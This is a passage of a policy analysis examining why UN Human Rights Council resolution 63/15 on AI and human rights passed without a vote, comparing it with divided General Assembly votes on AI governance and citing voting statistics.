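### Why the missing statements matter

Several passages in 63/15 leave room for different readings, and explanations of position would show which reading each government accepts.

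According to Shany, the Council used the passage on international law to reaffirm that such law applies to the design, development, deployment, use and governance of AI. He adds that the applicable law may include international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) and the principles of the UN Charter, as well as human rights law. His summary supports the broad wording in the Swiss agency's report.

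A government that wants to keep the Council from addressing military AI could have said it understood the passage to cover only human rights law. It would still be bound by the law of armed conflict, but it could then deny having agreed that the Council should apply that law to AI.

A government with a large technology industry could also have said that it understood "technology transfer" to mean voluntary transfers on mutually agreed terms. Such a statement would matter mainly in later negotiations, when developing countries might cite resolution 63/15 as agreed language for a broader promise.

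States may also have commented on the resolution's mention of the right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment. When the Council first recognised this right in 2021, China, India, Japan and Russia abstained. China, India and Japan had Council seats in October 2026 and could have asked for a vote on the resolution, but didn't. They may have dropped their doubts about the right, repeated them in an explanation of position, or decided that the mention wasn't worth a dispute.

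India's position could matter most in practice, because India dissociated itself from the Council's main paragraph on AI in 2023. If it did not object in 2026, campaigners could tell Indian officials that their government had let the new wording on human oversight pass.

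## Why was there no vote, when other UN texts on AI were voted on?

The Council adopts most of its resolutions without a vote, so consensus was the most likely result for the AI text from the day Bangladesh announced it. Governments have disagreed much more in New York. Seven weeks after the Council acted, a committee of the General Assembly approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. Some of the states that opposed the draft had let the Council's resolution pass, and two of them had probably helped write it.

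### How often the Council votes

| Session | Texts adopted | Without a vote | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59th (June–July 2025) | 26 | 19 | 73% |
| 60th (September–October 2025) | 37 | 30 | 81% |
| 61st (February–March 2026) | 38 | 28 | 74% |
| 62nd (June–July 2026) | 28 | 25 | 89% |
| 63rd (September–October 2026) | 37 | At most 34 | At most 92% |

Most of these counts come from the Universal Rights Group, a Geneva think tank whose published percentages are not always right. Its *Report on the 61st session of the Human Rights Council* (2026) puts the share of resolutions adopted without a vote at 81 per cent in its opening summary and 74 per cent further down. The correct figure is 74 per cent (28 of 38). The 81 per cent figure is from the group's report on the 60th session and was probably copied from there.

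The 59th session is harder to count because the summary and table in Universal Rights Group (2025) disagree. The summary gives 25 adopted texts and six votes, but the table lists 26 texts and seven votes. UN Geneva (2025) confirms that there were 26 texts, made up of 25 resolutions and one decision. The seventh vote is doubtful because the table shows exactly the same result for a text on protecting children online as for one on international cooperation. If that is a copying error, the Council adopted 20 of the 26 texts (77 per cent) without a vote.

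The figure for the 62nd session comes from Universal Rights Group's *Report on the 62nd session of the Human Rights Council* (2026). No full count was found for the 63rd session. Velez names three resolutions that went to a vote, and there may have been others.

Over the four sessions with full counts, the Council adopted 102 of 129 texts (79 per cent) without a vote. Resolutions on particular countries lower this share. At the 59th session, 16 of the 20 texts adopted under item 3, the agenda item that Bangladesh used, passed without a vote, so a group with an ordinary item 3 text could usually expect to avoid one.

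### Votes on AI in New York

| Date | Text | Result (for–against–abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Assembly resolution 78/265, on AI and development | No vote |
| July 2025 | Council resolution 59/11, on digital technologies and human rights | No vote |
| 80th Assembly session | Assembly resolution 80/215, on digital technologies and human rights | 174–3–4 |
| February 2026 | Assembly appointment of the UN's scientific panel on AI | 117–2–2 |
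| October 2026 | Council resolution 63/15, on AI and human rights | No vote |
| November 2026 | Assembly committee draft on AI governance | 79–57–47 |

In 2024 the UN General Assembly could still agree on AI. The United States led resolution 78/265, which more than 120 other states had backed by the time the Assembly adopted it, according to NE Herald's *UN General Assembly adopts 'landmark' resolution on promoting artificial intelligence*. A few months later the United States supported the Chinese-led resolution on helping poorer countries with AI, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence* reports.

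In August 2025 the Assembly also agreed by consensus on how to set up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, said this "sends a strong signal to the world" of the UN's relevance, according to the United Nations account of the meeting. But a speaker for a group of developing countries said the group's flexibility in the talks should not be mistaken for giving up its priorities, which included help with building capacity.

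Six months later the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel's 40 members. It argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate, according to the news aggregator Particle News. Only Paraguay joined it in voting no. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine did so because it objected to a Russian expert on the list, Andrei Neznamov, according to Lederer's Associated Press report, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. Ukraine still supported the panel itself, according to the United Nations summary of the debate.

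The vote on resolution 80/215, the successor to 78/213, was similarly lopsided. The names of the three states that voted against it and their reasons have not been found. The United States is a likely candidate, but this is an inference from its other votes in 2026.

A text that almost every delegation has negotiated and accepted can still go to a vote. In November 2025, the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved a draft on information technology for development by 174 votes to 2, with 1 abstention. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025) lists the committee's vice-chair as the main sponsor. A vice-chair usually takes over a draft once delegations have agreed on a common text, so the vote probably did little more than record one or two objections.

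### What the November draft asked for

Russia's draft on AI governance went to the same committee a year later, on 24 November 2026 in New York. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). The full Assembly was due to consider the 13-paragraph draft in December.

In the draft, the Assembly backs the UN as a forum for governments to discuss how civilian AI could support development, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which draws on a UN press release. The draft also covers support for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, and the Russian legal news agency RAPSI (2026) describes that support as the draft's subject.

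Much of this resembles the Geneva resolution. Kommersant quotes a statement that human rights must be respected, protected and promoted throughout the life cycle of AI systems, which is almost word for word the UN's agreed language. According to the Russian state news site Vesti (2026), the sponsors stressed that AI should not be the monopoly of a few states or companies, and called for wider access for developing countries. In October, the Council had expressed much the same worry about concentration.

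The opponents' reasons, as EconoTimes reports them, had little to do with human rights:

| Speaker | Position | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | The draft favoured particular technologies and approaches |
| Ireland, for the European Union | Against | It departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN digital policy process before the real discussions had begun |
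| Canada, also for Australia and New Zealand | Objected | Mainly procedure |
| United Kingdom | Objected | The vote showed that there was no consensus |
| Mexico | In favour | But states should respect the mandates that the Assembly had given the panel and the Dialogue |
| Zambia | Abstained | No secured funding for poorer countries to take part properly in the second Dialogue |

EconoTimes does not say which technologies the United States had in mind, but a preference for open-source AI would fit the complaint. If that was the problem, the United States might also have disliked the Geneva resolution, whose preamble calls for access to open models.

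The "separate process" in the European Union's complaint may be the review of the Global Digital Compact, which world leaders planned for the Assembly's 82nd session, opening in September 2027. If the Assembly had already adopted Russian wording on how the UN should govern AI, European diplomats would start the review arguing against agreed language.

Russia replied that the draft created no duplicate processes. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, accused Western states of trying to delay important decisions, Kommersant reports. Cuba said developing countries needed a real part in making AI and setting the rules for it.

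The draft passed although only 43 per cent of the states recorded as voting or abstaining supported it, because abstentions do not count towards the majority. Kommersant reports 42 abstentions instead of 47, which would raise the share by about one percentage point.

Votes were common in this committee that week. EconoTimes reports that the committee voted on 12 of the 13 texts it approved at that stage. *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026), also from EconoTimes, describes another batch, in which nine of 12 texts went to a vote. The committee therefore voted on 21 of 25 drafts, while the Council usually votes on about one in five. But most of the other reported votes were much more lopsided. A text on sand and dust storms passed by 179 to 3, with the United States opposed because it mentioned meetings in Tehran, and one on trade passed by 134 to 3. The AI draft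 had 57 opponents, which needs a separate explanation.

Russia's sponsorship may partly explain the opposition. Many Western governments are reluctant to support any Russian initiative while the war in Ukraine continues, and the list of co-sponsors would not have reassured them. Canada's emphasis on procedure is consistent with this, although its procedural objections may also have been sincere. No comparable draft from a less controversial sponsor came before the committee, so it is impossible to say how many of the 57 votes against the draft were objections to its content rather than to Russia.

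### Did it matter that the United States had no seat?

The United States was not a member of the Council in 2026. Its last term ended in December 2024. The Western group's seven seats belonged to France, Iceland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

The United States' absence from the Council probably mattered a good deal. Any Council member can force a vote alone, and the United States had shown with the scientific panel that it would do so even with almost no support. The states most likely to request a vote on its behalf were Argentina and Israel, which had voted with it against the trade text, and Paraguay, which had voted with it on the panel. None of them had a Council seat either. If the United States had been a member, the AI resolution might well have passed by 46 votes to 1.

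But many other opponents of the November draft in New York were members of the Council. Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom all had seats, as did nine EU countries. Assuming the EU countries voted as a bloc, at least 12 Council members had opposed that draft, and any of them could have called a vote in Geneva. China and India could also have done so, and both had dissociated themselves from wording on AI in 2023.

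US membership of the Council does not always lead to a vote either. The United States was a member in July 2023, when the Council adopted resolution 53/29, which includes a long paragraph on AI, without a vote. US policy has changed since then. The United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in 2024, but two years later it was trying to stop the appointment of a UN panel on AI.

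### Sponsors from several regions

Bangladesh's core group included Austria and Greece, which made a vote awkward for the EU members of the Council. They would have had to vote against a text that two fellow EU states had helped draft. Egypt and Kuwait gave the group a similar link to African, Arab and Muslim-majority states. Russia had no Western partner for its November draft, and Austria and Greece presumably voted against it with the rest of the EU.

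A mixed group of sponsors helps a text avoid a vote, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. The Assembly adopted China's 2024 resolution without a vote, although it had no Western sponsors when it was tabled. The vice-chair's draft on information technology went to a vote even though it belonged to no bloc.

For Geneva, the best evidence that the sponsors mattered is how many of the members that could have objected had colleagues in the core group. This evidence is circumstantial, since none of those members has said publicly that Austria or Greece persuaded it not to request a vote.

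### Familiar wording and missing subjects

Agreed language looks like a weaker explanation for the absence of a vote after what happened in November. Russia's draft included the standard sentence on human rights throughout the life cycle, but 57 states voted against it. Familiar wording removes one reason to object, but a government can still object to the rest of the text or to the state proposing it.

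In Geneva the wording probably mattered more, because the whole resolution was about human rights. The Council had also adopted resolution 59/11 without a vote only 15 months earlier. A member voting against the same ideas in October 2026 would have had to explain what had changed.

Leaving out divisive subjects, most obviously military AI, can likewise help avoid a vote but does not guarantee consensus. In late 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a general text on military AI by 166 votes to 5, and one on AI in the command of nuclear weapons by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia opposed these efforts, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Neither had a seat on the Human Rights Council in 2026, so neither could have called a vote there, but a passage on nuclear command would have troubled some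 members too. Russia's November draft excluded military uses but still split the committee.

Surveillance is a more plausible explanation. The General Assembly's 2023 resolution deals with it at length, and that resolution's successor, 80/215, went to a vote. Civil society groups, by contrast, found the Council's text too weak on surveillance. This contrast fits the idea that the core group reached consensus by saying less. But nobody knows whether the three opponents of 80/215 objected to the language on surveillance, to some other paragraph, or to the UN dealing with digital technology at all.

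### A discussion and a report

The Council's requests for a discussion and a report gave members little to fight over, and the core group did not ask for a permanent expert. Low cost by itself, however, is a poor guide to whether the Council will vote. Universal Rights Group's figures for the 59th session make this clear:

| Text | Estimated additional cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eritrea | $16,400 | Vote |
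| Cooperation with Ukraine | $30,000 | Vote |
| International solidarity | $87,100 | Vote |
| Climate change | $245,300 | No vote |
| Safety of journalists | $256,900 | No vote |

Members voted on the cheaper texts because they disagreed about the subject. A larger request, particularly a new mandate in a year of budget cuts, could still have caused trouble for Bangladesh's group. Keeping the requests small probably helped by not giving doubtful governments an extra argument.

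### Who should govern AI?

The most important difference between the two texts is probably that states in Geneva discussed what governments should do to protect people's rights when AI is involved, while states in New York were asked what role the UN should have in governing AI. They were also asked how the UN should support two bodies that had only just begun work.

That second question divided states even when they agreed about human rights. The United States thought the scientific panel was outside the UN's mandate. The European Union had welcomed the panel and the Dialogue, but in November it objected to a new resolution that would get ahead of an agreed timetable. Mexico voted yes but asked states to respect the mandates. These governments could care more about how a text defined an institution's role than about what it said on rights.

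The Council mostly avoided the question of which body should write the rules for AI. The preamble of 63/15 mentions the panel and the Dialogue, but a government could accept the resolution without conceding that role to the Council, the Assembly or any other body. The resolution asks for more "coherence" between initiatives but doesn't say which of them should lead.

This explains the European members' silence better than the absence of the United States does. But it does not explain why three states opposed resolution 80/215, which was also a human rights text. The two explanations work best together. The subject and the sponsors gave most Council members no strong reason to object, and the United States, the government most likely to object alone, had no seat. Comparing the texts cannot separate the effect of the subject from that of the sponsor, because Russia led the only draft that divided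 states so sharply.

### What is consensus worth?

About four in five Council texts pass without a vote, so the lack of one on the AI resolution is little evidence of how strongly governments support it. It also doesn't show that the wording was easy to agree, because a resolution can be recorded as adopted by consensus even after members have voted several times on amendments to it. At the 62nd session, Universal Rights Group counts three votes on whole resolutions and nine on amendments, all nine of which the Council rejected. States withdrew another 11 amendments. No published account mentions an amendment to the AI draft.

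Consensus is most useful to those who want to reuse the text. No state voted against resolution 63/15, so a delegation that later wants to reject its wording will need an explanation of position or a dissociation to support its objection. The sponsors of Russia's November draft do not have this advantage. If they quote a new phrase from it, 57 governments can answer that they voted against the draft.

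A lopsided vote can be stronger evidence of support than consensus. In the vote on resolution 80/215, 174 governments recorded their approval. For 63/15, the known evidence is that it had 13 sponsors and that none of the Council's 47 members asked for a vote.
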